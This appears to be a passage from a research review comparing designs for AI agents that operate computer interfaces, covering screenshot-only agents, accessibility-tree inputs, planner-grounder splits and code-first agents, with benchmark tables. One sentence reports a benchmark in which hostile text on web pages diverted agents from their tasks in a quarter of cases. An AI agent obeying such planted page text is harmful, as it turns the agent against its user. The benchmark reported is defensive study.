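| General model | After interface training | Before | After | Share of misses removed |
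|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | UI-TARS-7B | 1.6 | 35.7 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | With Video2GUI's data | 26.8 | 41.9 | 21% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | With Video2GUI's data | 41.2 | 56.9 | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | UI-Venus-2-27B | 65.2 | 74.1 | 26% |

The gain from training has shrunk from 34 points to 9, but training has consistently removed between a fifth and a third of misses. The recipes, amounts of data and model sizes all differ, so this is a rough pattern at best.

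Interface training makes a larger difference to whole tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the desktop benchmark, the Venus team's training raised the 9B model from 41.8% to 70.8% and the 27B model from 62.0% to 80.5%, removing about half of each model's failures. The 9B model with interface training beat the 27B model without it by almost nine points, so the training helped more here than tripling the number of parameters. On REAL, a set of tasks on replicas of well-known websites, the 9B model went from 18.2% to 76.9%. The developers made these measurements themselves, and the agents do not all have the same actions available.

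A large general model can still do as well or better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified, ahead of UI-Venus-2-27B. On the much longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the Venus team's training raised the 27B model's score from 0% to 2.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Anthropic and OpenAI may well train their models on interface data too, so the effect of scale can't be separated from that of specialised training in these results. They suggest, however, that a small model with excellent interface training still lacks something that long tasks require.

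## The view that the screenshot is enough

ByteDance built UI-TARS to work from screenshots alone, and the American companies that sell GUI agents also started with screenshots. In October 2024, Anthropic trained its general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look at a screen, move a cursor and type, which the industry calls computer use. Developers had previously built special tools and environments to suit each model, and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* says that "we can make the model fit the tools" instead.

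OpenAI made a similar case three months later in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which describes the screen, mouse and keyboard as a "universal interface" and credits a "single general action space" for the model's ability to work in many environments. Such an agent doesn't need an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. It can therefore reach what OpenAI calls the "long tail", the many uses of software for which nobody has built a connection.

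Academic supporters give further reasons to prefer screenshots to text descriptions of the interface. *Breaking the Data Barrier* (2025) points out that a screenshot doesn't depend on an application's internal structure and avoids the noise in accessibility trees. *ScaleTrack* (2025) notes that structured text uses many tokens and is hard to obtain from desktop and iOS applications. *UI-TARS* observes that reading such text can also require system-level permissions.

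Supporters also like that screenshots match the way people work. This matters mainly because designers arrange the screen to be understood by sight. They grey out a button that doesn't work yet and put related fields side by side. Most users also notice and complain when the visible layout breaks, but people who don't use a screen reader may not notice a broken accessibility tree.

### Three premises

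The argument depends on three premises:

1. A screen is always available.
2. The screen carries what the task needs.
3. One learned policy can serve every interface.

The safest of these arguments is that the screen is available. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, uses screenshots as its main observation because they were available on every platform. Accessibility trees came from a different programming interface on each operating system, with different gaps and amounts of noise. Some workplace software can also be operated only through the screen. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use, the Skills API* quotes a customer whose agents work in healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. The customer's longest claims workflow used to take 32 minutes, and still took 13 after an update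 that let Claude take several actions per turn.

None of the later tests in this report casts doubt on whether the screen is available. But its availability only shows that a general agent must be able to work from screenshots, not that the agent should ignore an accessibility tree or a file it can read.

The screenshot is enough only if the screen also shows the information the task requires. A single screenshot often doesn't. For example, it may not show whether a spreadsheet cell holds a number or a formula. Supporters usually answer that the agent only has to be able to reach the information by clicking, although it then has to remember what it found. Some information also disappears too quickly. Anthropic compared Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook, because the model received separate stills and could miss a notification that appeared between them.

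Whether the screenshot is enough depends partly on why long tasks fail. If an agent stops because the screen looks right while the saved file is wrong, the screenshot was not enough. If it forgets an earlier result or plans badly, the problem may be in the model, and a different kind of input might not help. Hostile text on a page also reaches the model through either a screenshot or the page's structure. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), such text diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average.

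The most demanding premise is that one policy can operate every interface. Anthropic trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and was surprised by how quickly the skill generalised. That is encouraging, but the company did not publish a comparison of Claude's performance on programs inside and outside the training set. The model also completed only 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks.

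OpenAI's examples give this view less support. Its agent created a shopping list in the to-do application Todoist in ten out of ten attempts, but formatted text correctly in an online HTML editor in only four out of ten. OpenAI attributes such failures partly to interfaces the model had rarely seen in training, and partly to imprecise text editing. On a site for hiring venues, the agent succeeded in three out of ten attempts, and in eight out of ten when the prompt gave the exact hours and told it to check the filters. Ten attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that the agent lacked knowledge of the site more than the ability to operate it.

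Two direct tests of this premise are whether the skill still works when an interface looks different and whether it carries over to unfamiliar applications and operating systems.

### One action language, many drivers

A universal agent also needs actions that work across operating systems, which accept input in different ways. In OS-Omni, the model writes a common action such as a click, a keyboard shortcut, text entry, a scroll or a drag, or ends the task with `DONE` or `FAIL`. The harness then translates the action into input that the current system accepts.

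When the model outputs a click on a gear icon, the harness carries it out through a driver for that operating system. On Linux, the driver is PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard. On Windows and macOS, it is the system's own runtime. On Android, the harness sends a tap through ADB, a tool developers use to control a phone from a computer, and on iOS it uses XCUITest, Apple's testing framework. The model doesn't have to learn any of these drivers, and a developer can replace one without retraining the model.

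On desktops, the model usually writes a few lines of PyAutoGUI code. One snippet in the benchmark's documentation clicks a spreadsheet cell, waits 0.3 seconds, types a formula and presses Enter. The harness allows only mouse and keyboard commands, pauses, simple loops and printing. It blocks the Python modules that could open files or run shell commands, so an agent can't edit the spreadsheet file directly and still count as a screenshot-only success.

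OS-Omni also has a structured version of the action language, in which each action has a name and a fixed set of parameters. A tap can target a pixel, a position relative to the screen's width and height, or an entry in the accessibility tree when the harness supplies one. A shared action language is therefore compatible with the view that agents should also receive the interface's structure.

Platforms do not fully share a set of actions either. Apple's *Ferret-UI Lite* (2025) lists 15 actions, and eight of them, including tapping, dragging and typing, work on all platforms. Right-clicks, double-clicks and keyboard shortcuts apply only to desktops and the web, while long presses, opening an app and the home and back commands apply only to phones. A model still has to learn which actions suit each device.

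The 12 OS-Omni tasks that involve two devices show that the screen can serve as a common interface even across devices. A program called scrcpy displays an Android phone in a window on an Ubuntu or Windows desktop, and the agent operates both with the desktop's mouse and keyboard. The agent has to move files between the devices itself. In an earlier version, the harness ran a separate episode on each device and transferred the file between them.

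A common language lets models train on recordings from several platforms together, which is useful because most public recordings come from phones. A common language doesn't guarantee equal skill across platforms, though. The strongest agent in OS-Omni completed 85.4% of the Linux tasks but 41.7% of the iOS tasks.

### One model, or a planner and a pointer

Supporters of screenshots disagree about whether to divide the work between models. Some train a single model to choose each action and locate its target. Others have a general model plan in words and pass a description of the target, such as "the gear icon beside the account name", to a smaller model trained to locate it on the screen.

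UI-TARS is the best-known example of a single model. *ScaleTrack* also puts Aguvis in this group, describing it as a unified agent with one action space and explicit planning, trained on data from several platforms. *UI-TARS* argues that systems made of several components depend on prompts and workflows that developers write by hand and must revise whenever tasks or interfaces change. An error in one component can derail the rest, and the underlying models rarely learn from new tasks. A single model can learn from the whole process, and what it learns about one application may help with another.

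ByteDance acknowledges the drawback that a single model also needs recordings of whole tasks, which are scarce, while a grounding model needs only screenshots with labelled targets.

Agent S2, from the company Simular Research, takes the other approach. Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agent S2* that general models often do worse than specialists on particular subtasks, and that fine-tuning a model for one skill can weaken its others. In their system, a general model called the manager divides the instruction into subgoals. A worker, also a general model, chooses actions and describes their targets in words. The manager revises the remaining plan after every subgoal, not only after a failure.

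Agent S2's worker sends each target to one of three grounding tools. For most clicks, it uses UI-TARS-72B, the best-known single model. To select a passage of text, it uses a conventional text-recognition program to find the first and last words. For spreadsheets, it sets cell values through a code interface instead of clicking and typing. Agent S2 observes only screenshots, but it is not strictly a screenshot-only agent, because some of its actions bypass the mouse and keyboard.

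*GTA1* (Yang et al., 2025), led by Salesforce, divides the work more simply, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the planner. At each step, o3 receives the instruction, the earlier steps and the screenshot, and proposes several next actions. A judge, which can be o3 itself, picks one. If the action needs a position, the grounding model receives the chosen proposal and the screenshot and outputs a point. The system compares only single next steps because many computer actions are hard to undo, which makes it unsafe to try out whole sequences.

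The grounding model learns from the yes-or-no click reward described earlier. Requiring it to write out its reasoning first lowered its accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 50.1% to 46.9% and made little difference on two other grounding tests. Reasoning did help a model that had to consider the task and its earlier steps, raising its success rate on AndroidWorld from 39% to 44%. These results fit the idea that reasoning helps a model choose an action but mostly doesn't help it point to a known target.

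Dividing the work also limits the information available for choosing where to click. GTA1's grounding model doesn't receive the history of the task. If a window contains two gear icons and the planner writes only "click the gear", the grounding model can't determine which one the task requires. A single model that does both jobs can use everything in its input when it writes the coordinates. Agent S2 reduces the problem by letting the worker refine its description after a missed click.

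### What the comparisons show

The fairest comparisons use the same general model on both sides. The table gives success rates on the original OSWorld for different step limits. A dash means that the two papers report no figure.

| Agent | Design | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single model | 15.5 | 26.0 | 28.0 | – |
| Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Planner and grounding tools | 27.0 | 34.5 | – | – |
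| UI-TARS-72B | Single model | 22.7 | 24.6 | – | – |
| OpenAI's agent, based on o3 | Single model | – | – | – | 42.9 |
| GTA1-7B with o3, one proposal per step | Planner and grounding model | – | 41.3 | 43.4 | – |
| GTA1-7B with o3, eight proposals per step | Planner and grounding model | – | 43.4 | 45.2 | – |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11.5 points higher inside Agent S2 than alone at 15 steps, and 8.5 points higher at 50. But Agent S2 also adds the manager, stored experience from other tasks and knowledge from the web, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the separate grounding model. In a narrower test, Agashe and colleagues changed only the model that located targets. Grounding models with seven billion parameters gave better results in that role than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is direct evidence that specialised grounding helps.

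Choosing among the three grounding tools contributed less. On a sample of 65 tasks, it raised the success rate from 27.7% to 30.8% at 15 steps (two more tasks) and from 33.9% to 38.5% at 50 steps (three more tasks).

The comparison with o3 is much closer. With one proposal per step, GTA1 finished 0.5 points ahead of OpenAI's agent, or about two of the 369 tasks, although it had half as many steps. Eight proposals per step added another 1.8 points. Most of GTA1's lead therefore came from sampling, which doesn't require separate models. In the GTA1 paper's tests, the same method let UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a single model, complete more tasks in 15 steps with 32 proposals than in 100 steps with one.

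Dividing the work does make the planner easy to replace. On OSWorld-Verified, switching GTA1's planner from o3 to GPT-5 added about eight points, while enlarging its grounding model from 7 to 32 billion parameters added about two. A developer can switch planners as soon as a better general model comes out, without training anything.

The results on phones are mixed. In the *MAI-UI Technical Report*, a single model with 235 billion parameters completed 41.7% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro with a separate grounding model completed 46.3%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with the same grounding model completed 43.8%. The single model did better on the 45 tasks that require interaction with the user, completing 51.1%, compared with 24.4% for the Gemini pair and 37.8% for the Claude pair. Its developers say the overall comparison isn't strictly fair to their model, because the pairs had stronger planners.

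Separate grounding models were most useful when strong planners were bad at pointing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, against 50.1% for GTA1's 7B grounding model. That gap has since narrowed as general models have become better at pointing. Single models have also improved at whole tasks. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 52.9% on OSWorld-Verified, according to *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026), almost the same as the 53.1% that GTA1-7B scored with the much more capable o3 as its planner.

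The two-model design is still useful for research. *DeskForge* (2026) keeps one planner fixed and changes only the weights of the model that supplies screen locations, so a difference in task success comes from grounding rather than planning. *ClawGUI* (2026) provides a shared harness for training and testing both designs. But *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the harness around a single general model. That harness controls what the model sees and what the system checks at each step, and it can provide better checks and memory without a second model.

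### Computer use becomes a built-in ability

Commercial developers have moved towards single general models. In October 2025, Google released a separate, specialised model for computer use, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, 2025). On 24 June 2026, it made computer use a built-in tool of Gemini 3.5 Flash, its main fast model (Quiros, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026), so developers no longer need a dedicated model for agents that operate browsers, phones and desktops.

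OpenAI followed a similar path. Its first computer-use model combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning and powered a separate product called Operator. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* presented the company's first general-purpose model with native computer use. Anthropic had built computer use into its general Claude model from the start. These releases show that leading developers no longer consider a separate model necessary for accurate clicking. They don't show that a single model is always better, since a company may prefer to maintain one model instead of two.

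The change also makes the screenshot one source of information among several. Gemini 3.5 Flash can combine computer use with web search, maps and calls to a developer's own functions, so an agent doesn't have to click through a website for every fact. Anthropic went further in August 2026 by adding a browser tool to Claude that reads a page's structure alongside the screenshot and acts on a specific field or button. According to Anthropic, the tool targets web elements more reliably than pixels alone.

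## The view that the model should also get the interface's structure

Anthropic's browser tool follows the view that a model should get the interface's structure as well as a picture of it. People who hold this view accept that a general agent must be able to work from pixels, but they object to making it do so when the structure is available. The browser or operating system that drew a gear icon already stores its name, role, and exact position and size, so having the model estimate these from a picture adds an avoidable source of error.

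A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this could matter. Suppose a step succeeds when the model picks the right control, with probability $p$, and its click then lands on that control, with probability $h$. A task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$(p\,h)^n$$

If both probabilities are 0.95, a 20-step task succeeds about 13% of the time. If the system supplies the correct rectangle, $h$ rises to nearly 1 and the success rate rises to about 36%. The gap would be smaller for agents that can retry and larger on dense screens, where clicks miss more often.

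Structure also lets an agent act on a control without relying on its position. Suppose a banner pushes the toolbar down 40 pixels just after the harness captures the screenshot. A click at the gear button's old coordinates misses, but a request to press the button by name can still reach it. After acting, the agent can read the control's new state, such as whether a checkbox is selected, instead of judging it from a few changed pixels.

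### One toolbar in four forms

Suppose a webmail page has a toolbar with three controls: the word "Reply", a bin icon for deleting messages and the same 24-pixel gear. There are four common ways to pass the page's structure to a model.

The most direct is to write out the accessibility tree as text:

```
toolbar "Message tools"
  [1] button "Reply"             centre (870, 324)  60 x 24
  [2] button "Delete"            centre (947, 324)  24 x 24
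  [3] button "Account settings"  centre (983, 324)  24 x 24
```

When the model outputs `click [3]`, the harness looks up the third entry in the text list of interface elements and either has the system press that button or clicks its centre. The list takes about a hundred tokens, while a screenshot of the whole screen takes 2,040 in Qwen3-VL.

Set-of-Mark, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023 for images in general, puts the same numbers on the screenshot. The harness draws a box around each control, with a 1 beside "Reply", a 2 beside the bin and a 3 beside the gear. The model again answers with a number instead of coordinates. The boxes' positions usually come from the accessibility tree or the DOM.

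SeeAct, a web agent from Ohio State University (2024), works in two stages. GPT-4V first looks at the screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as "click the gear to open the account settings". A small ranking model then selects likely elements from the DOM, and GPT-4V chooses among them as in a multiple-choice test:

```
A. <button>Reply</button>
B. <button aria-label="Delete">
C. <button aria-label="Account settings">
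D. None of the above
```

Microsoft's OmniParser (2024) needs only the screenshot. One model detects the regions that look clickable, a text-recognition program reads any words in them, and another model describes the icons:

```
1  text  "Reply"
2  icon  "bin for deleting items"
3  icon  "gear for settings"
```

OmniParser works even where an application provides no accessibility tree, but its detector can miss a control or report one that isn't there. It still depends on structure indirectly, because its developers took the bounding boxes used to train the detector from the DOMs of web pages.

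If a developer has not named the gear, the tree contains only an unnamed button and SeeAct's option C becomes a bare `<button>`, so neither identifies the control. A marked screenshot still shows a gear with a 3 beside it, and OmniParser still describes the icon from its appearance.

Readable marks are hard to fit between closely spaced icons such as the bin and the gear, which are 12 pixels apart. In SeeAct's tests, Set-of-Mark was ineffective on web pages, and the best method combined the page's HTML with the screenshot. That method still did much worse than having a person carry out GPT-4V's written plans by hand, which completed 51.1% of the tasks on live websites.

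In the appendix to OS-Omni, a cross-platform benchmark, Shen and colleagues write that marks can improve localisation if the model can reason over separate numbered regions, but can also clutter the screen or draw the model towards marked regions irrelevant to the task. They treat marks as a diagnostic test. An agent that fails on a plain screenshot but succeeds with marks had trouble finding the control, while one that fails in both cases probably has a faulty plan. They therefore keep results with marks separate from screenshot-only results.

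### The cost in time and steps

The structure of a large interface can take up much of the model's input. A toolbar might have three entries, but a spreadsheet can have thousands, many irrelevant to the task. *OpAgent* (2026) argues that text from HTML or the DOM is fragile and that the noise in modern websites often overwhelms an agent's reasoning.

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026), in *OSWorld-Human*, measured how adding the accessibility tree changes the number of steps an agent takes. They ran Agent S2, with GPT-4.1 as its planner, on one OSWorld task from each of nine applications, first with screenshots alone, then with the tree added, and then with both the tree and marks. They cut the tree off at 10,000 tokens. The table gives the number of steps the agent took on each task, up to a limit of 50, in order of the steps taken with screenshots alone, fewest first.

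| Application | Screenshot | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot, tree and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLC | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Operating system | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| VS Code | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Chrome | 11 | 8 | 17 |
| Thunderbird | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| LibreOffice Calc | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| LibreOffice Writer | 21 | 50 | 16 |
| LibreOffice Impress | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| GIMP | 49 | 17 | 12 |
| Total | 161 | 216 | 136 |

Adding the tree increased the number of steps in five tasks and reduced it in three. All three LibreOffice tasks ran to the limit. A 10,000-token extract may leave out the part of a large document that the agent needs, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Adding marks as well brought the total below that of screenshots alone, possibly because marks connect each entry in the text to a place in the picture, so the model doesn't have to match the two itself.

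These are single tasks, and the step counts do not show whether the agent succeeded, since a short run may mean that it gave up early. The comparison cannot establish which input is best, but it does show that a long, unfiltered tree can make an agent slower.

The tree also takes between 3 and 26 seconds to produce, depending on the application, while drawing the marks added almost no time. In another of their tests, Agent S2 took just over 40 minutes for 50 steps, or about 48 seconds per step, nearly all of it spent on calls to large models. A tree that takes 26 seconds would make each of those steps about 50% longer.

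Success rates from the early OSWorld leaderboard are more favourable to structure. Abhyankar and colleagues list three agents based on GPT-4, each limited to 15 steps. The agent that received only the tree completed 11.7% of tasks, the one with a screenshot and the tree 11.4%, and the one with marks 11.5%. These scores differ by about one task, so for the models of 2024, adding a picture to a filtered tree did not measurably improve results.

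### Controls that developers did not name

A tree can also be too sparse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, checked for missing descriptions in Rico (2017) and AndroidControl (2024), two collections of Android screens that developers use to train and test agents. They counted an element as needing a description if it showed no text of its own and was either an image or something the user could operate, such as a gear icon. In AndroidControl, about 43% of these elements had no description. Among input controls, such as text fields and switches, the figure was 73%, or 69% if the grey hint text inside a field counts as a name.

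The 43% is a share of the elements that need a description, which would exclude "Reply" because its text already names it. The unnamed elements make up about 9% of all visible elements in AndroidControl. The 43% is an upper bound, because the tree doesn't distinguish decorative pictures from meaningful ones. About 37% of the icons that respond to a tap had no description, and this figure is more relevant to agents.

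The problem was much worse in Rico, where about 82% of the elements that needed a description lacked one. AndroidControl covers a smaller set of apps, chosen because people could carry out tasks in them, and these may be better maintained than the apps in Rico's broad crawl, so the gap doesn't prove that developers have improved.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also matched 26,205 taps and long presses in recorded tasks to the elements people had touched. Among tappable icons, 70% of those people touched had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. Agents that depend on the tree may therefore do slightly better on tests built from such recordings than they would on the rest of the interface.

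The study did not run any agents, so it doesn't show how many failures the missing descriptions cause. Human demonstrations were not longer on screens with fewer descriptions, after controlling for the number of elements on the first screen. This is weak evidence about agents, since a person can recognise a gear icon by sight even if it has no description.

An agent that also gets a screenshot can do the same. The tree still gives an unnamed button's role, position and size, and the image shows what the button looks like. The agent can also read the label printed beside an unnamed text field. The missing descriptions are a strong argument against relying on the tree alone, but a much weaker one against combining it with a screenshot. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly recommend recovering the missing information from pixels to complement the tree.

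Another reply is that developers will label their controls better once agents depend on the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that an unnamed button causes trouble for both blind users and agents, so naming it helps both. But users have not rewarded good labelling so far. In Rico, apps rated above 4.5 had descriptions for 17.6% of the elements that needed them, and apps rated below 3.5 had them for 19.4%. Agents could change this if businesses start to lose customers whose agents cannot find the order button, but that is still speculation.

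### Tactile

Tactile, which Liu and colleagues published in mid-2026, is designed around the weaknesses of both inputs. It is a set of tools that an existing agent can call, not a new model. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software, so the same version works with several agents. Tactile is most complete on macOS and has early support for Windows.

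Tactile tries three sources of information in order:

1. Accessibility data comes first. If the tree has a usable entry for the control, the agent gets its name, state and supported actions, and Tactile can press the control through the operating system.
2. Text recognition comes second. If the control has no useful entry but shows readable text, Tactile finds the words on the screen and clicks their centre. It treats the result only as a position, with no information about the control's state.
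3. Vision is the fallback. Where neither source identifies the control, the model works from the screenshot as a screenshot-only agent would.

In the webmail example, Tactile directly presses an enabled button named "Account settings". If the page draws its whole toolbar as one picture, Tactile can still find "Reply" by its text, but the model has to recognise the gear icon by sight.

The agent gets this information by calling the `get_app_state` tool. The tool collects the accessibility entries and, depending on the mode, the recognised text and parts of the screenshot. It converts all positions to one coordinate system. If recognised text overlaps an accessibility button, the tool can merge the two into one candidate. It then ranks the candidates by properties such as visibility, enabled state, name quality and relevance to the task.

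To handle huge trees, Tactile gives the model only the compact, ranked list and saves the full record to a file for later inspection. The drawback is that a low-ranked control may become important later, and the model will not have seen it.

After an action that changes something, the agent observes the application again and looks for evidence of the effect, such as a closed dialog or a new item in a list. If the evidence is weak, Tactile records that instead of counting the step as confirmed. Its policy is to divide risky external actions, such as sending a message, into finding the control, drafting, checking and submitting.

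One recorded task was to schedule a meeting in the video-call program Zoom. Tactile kept 52 candidates from the first window. The number of elements rose to 412 with the scheduling dialog and to 468 with the date picker open. Each reading of the tree took 0.24 to 0.85 seconds, compared with 3 to 26 seconds in *OSWorld-Human*. The two measurements come from different operating systems and applications, but they show that reading the tree is not always slow.

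Some programs are less well labelled than Zoom. In the video editor CapCut, menus and export buttons have accessibility entries, but an agent needs vision to find the timeline and the handles for trimming clips. An agent editing a video would switch between accessibility data and vision within a single task.

Liu and colleagues tested Tactile with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on tasks from macOSWorld, a benchmark for Apple's desktop system. They counted a task as successful if the agent completed it within 100 steps.

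| Tasks | Codex alone | Codex with Tactile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.1% | 50.0% |
| Good accessibility data | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Poor accessibility data | 27.8% | 33.3% |

These percentages are consistent with 62 successes in 151 tasks without Tactile and 75 in 150 with it. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison in eight. Success rose by more percentage points where the accessibility data was good, as the design predicts. But the proportional increase was about a fifth in both groups, and the gain on poorly labelled applications was probably two tasks out of 36. The results are encouraging but don't firmly establish that accessibility data caused the improvement.

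A second test covered 96 tasks and four agents. With Tactile, Codex's score rose from 38.5% to 50.0%, Claude Code's from 33.3% to 43.8%, OpenCode's from 33.3% to 40.6% and Goose's from 41.7% to 43.8%. These gains are much weaker evidence than they look, because the score "with Tactile" for each task is the best result from three settings, one of which is the agent without Tactile. The score therefore can't fall below the baseline, and an agent that tried every task three times would also tend to gain. Liu and colleagues call the score an upper bound and say that future tests should use stronger visual-only agents for comparison.

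Keeping the mouse available as a fallback appears to be important, even for an agent that can use data made for screen readers. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday tasks in Windows. It completed 78.3% under normal conditions but only 41.7% when limited to the keyboard, which is how many blind people use a computer. The study did not test whether the accessibility tree helps a model.

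### What OpenAI says about its own agents

OpenAI has moved some way towards this view since 2025, when it argued for the screen as a universal interface. In March 2026, it reported that GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of the tasks in WebArena-Verified, a test of browser use, "when using both DOM- and screenshot-driven interaction". The quotation describes a test rather than a product. The same announcement gives a score of 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, another browser test, using screenshots alone. The two tests contain different tasks, so the scores can't show which input is better.

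The most direct statement about a product's use of interface structure concerns Atlas, a browser with a built-in ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers*, Atlas used ARIA tags, the labels and roles that web developers add for screen readers, to interpret a page's structure and controls. The help page advises site owners to add these tags to buttons, menus and forms, and doesn't mention screenshots. OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), and MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reports that some of its agent features are moving to ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension.

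OpenAI's computer use guide for outside developers describes two separate toolsets. One gives the model screenshots and lets it use the mouse and keyboard. The other lets it read a page's text and operate its controls. In the guide's example of the second, the model receives a reference, a role and a label for each control, such as a button labelled "Create badge". This resembles the written-out toolbar above, but without the positions. The developer's own code can also return images through this toolset, so an application can combine the two sources if the developer arranges it.

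On the desktop, it is less clear whether the model receives the interface's structure. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that Codex needs two permissions on a Mac, Screen Recording to see an application and Accessibility to click, type and navigate in it. The Accessibility permission alone doesn't mean that the model receives the accessibility tree. But a reviewer, in MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*, observed the model reasoning about reading an application's "accessibility tree". OpenAI's page also tells users to prefer a dedicated plugin or MCP server, where one exists, for reading data and for repeated operations.

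## The view that agents should work through code first

OpenAI's advice to prefer a plugin for reading data and repeated operations is a mild form of the code-first view. Yang and colleagues, at Salesforce AI Research, go much further. The main agent in their system, StateAct, has no mouse and runs code to read and change the files, databases and settings behind the screen. They support the design with a formal argument and results on long desktop tasks.

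### What one picture cannot settle

Let $s$ be the program state, $f(s)$ the screenshot it produces, and $G(s)$ the outcome of the task, which is 1 if the saved state meets the user's request and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet total that updates when the figures change. In state $s_1$, cell B7 contains the formula `=SUM(B2:B6)`. In state $s_2$, someone has typed 1240 into it. Unless B7 is selected, both states look the same on the screen, so

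$$f(s_1) = f(s_2), \qquad G(s_1) = 1, \qquad G(s_2) = 0$$

Any function $h$ that evaluates the outcome from the picture alone must return the same value for both states, so it is wrong about one of them.

An agent that works through code observes the state through another function, $g(s)$, such as a query to the file. A few lines of Python with openpyxl, a library for Excel workbooks, print the formula in the first state and the number in the second. The same script can write the formula into B7 and save the file. An agent that works through the screen has to click the right point first, and if the click selects the wrong cell, the agent types the formula there.

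The proof covers one screenshot at a time, so an agent can still find the formula by selecting B7 if it suspects that something is hidden. Yang and colleagues argue that working from screenshots becomes a greater disadvantage as tasks get longer, because small misreadings add up over hundreds of interdependent steps.

Code also gives only a partial view. Some of the state is in memory, such as the data of a web page's running scripts, which *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) counts as part of a browser's state. Reading a file from disk misses any changes that the user has not saved. The openpyxl library does not calculate formulas, so after the script writes the formula, the file contains no total until a spreadsheet program opens it and calculates one.

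### Where the argument stops

The argument doesn't apply when the goal is visual, as in image editing, page layout or chart styling, because the result has to be judged by how it looks. Yang and colleagues also exclude steps that exist only on the screen, such as dragging an object across a canvas, closing a dialog that no script can reach, or reading a value that the program displays but doesn't store anywhere accessible.

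The StateAct paper predicts that working on program state will help most where code can reach the data, and not at all where only appearance matters. Its results fit this loosely. On tasks that require tracking many items, StateAct's partial-credit score was 16 points higher than that of GPT-5.5 working from screenshots. On image, video and audio editing, it led by 7 points. But these are two different models, so the margins reflect more than the difference between code and pixels. The smallest lead, less than one point, came on six tasks in which the agent should ask the user a question, and neither kind of access helps much with that.

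### How StateAct works

The main agent has a shell, Python, a file editor, a viewer for image files and a checklist. It first has to find where each application keeps its data, partly from the model's general knowledge of common programs and partly by searching the disk. For Thunderbird, this would mean finding the profile folder, which contains files such as `virtualfolders.dat`.

StateAct's main agent hands some subgoals to subagents, each of which starts with an empty context and returns a short report. The subagent that handles websites reads the DOM as text, runs JavaScript and clicks elements by their identifiers in the page's markup, so StateAct depends on the interface's structure whenever it uses the web.

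A separate GUI subagent works with screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The main agent calls it only after failing to find a way through files, databases or the DOM, or when a step can be done only on the screen. The main agent called it in 28 of 108 tasks and in 1.1% of its own steps. Including the subagent's turns, GUI work made up about 11% of all model turns. In one of these tasks, the main agent wrote appointments directly into a calendar file and used the subagent only to look at the result in the calendar program.

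When the main agent reports that it has finished, a new copy of the model checks the saved result. This checker receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the main agent's reasoning or any expected answers. In one run, the Downloads folder held a complete copy of an imported calendar, but the checker found only 8 of its 14 events in the calendar program's own storage. The main agent has up to three rounds to fix problems the checker finds.

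When the input nears the context limit, the harness summarises the oldest steps and removes their images, but it stores the checklist separately and adds it to the input at every turn.

### Results on OSWorld 2.0

Yang and colleagues tested StateAct on OSWorld 2.0, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Both StateAct and the baseline use Claude Opus 4.8. The baseline comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). In it, the model receives screenshots, acts through Anthropic's computer-use tool and has up to 500 steps. Partial credit is the share of checkpoint points earned on each task, averaged across tasks.

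| System | Tasks fully completed (%) | Partial credit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot-driven baseline | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| StateAct | 26.9 | 61.6 |
| StateAct without the final check | 23.1 | 57.5 |
| StateAct without summaries and checklist | 21.3 | 58.7 |
| StateAct with the main agent operating the screen itself | 18.5 | 51.3 |
| StateAct with a weaker GUI subagent | 18.5 | 43.2 |
| Shell only | 15.7 | 45.9 |

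The increase in full completion is about seven tasks. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time.

The difference in cost is much clearer. The baseline cost about $72 per task and StateAct about $7.8. StateAct produced 100,000 output tokens per task and the baseline 224,000. At equal prices per token, the shorter output can explain at most $10 of the $65 saving. The rest must come from the input, probably because the baseline sent screenshots and a long history to the model at every step. A lower reasoning setting may also explain some of the saving, since the baseline ran at the highest level and Yang and colleagues describe theirs only as "adaptive".

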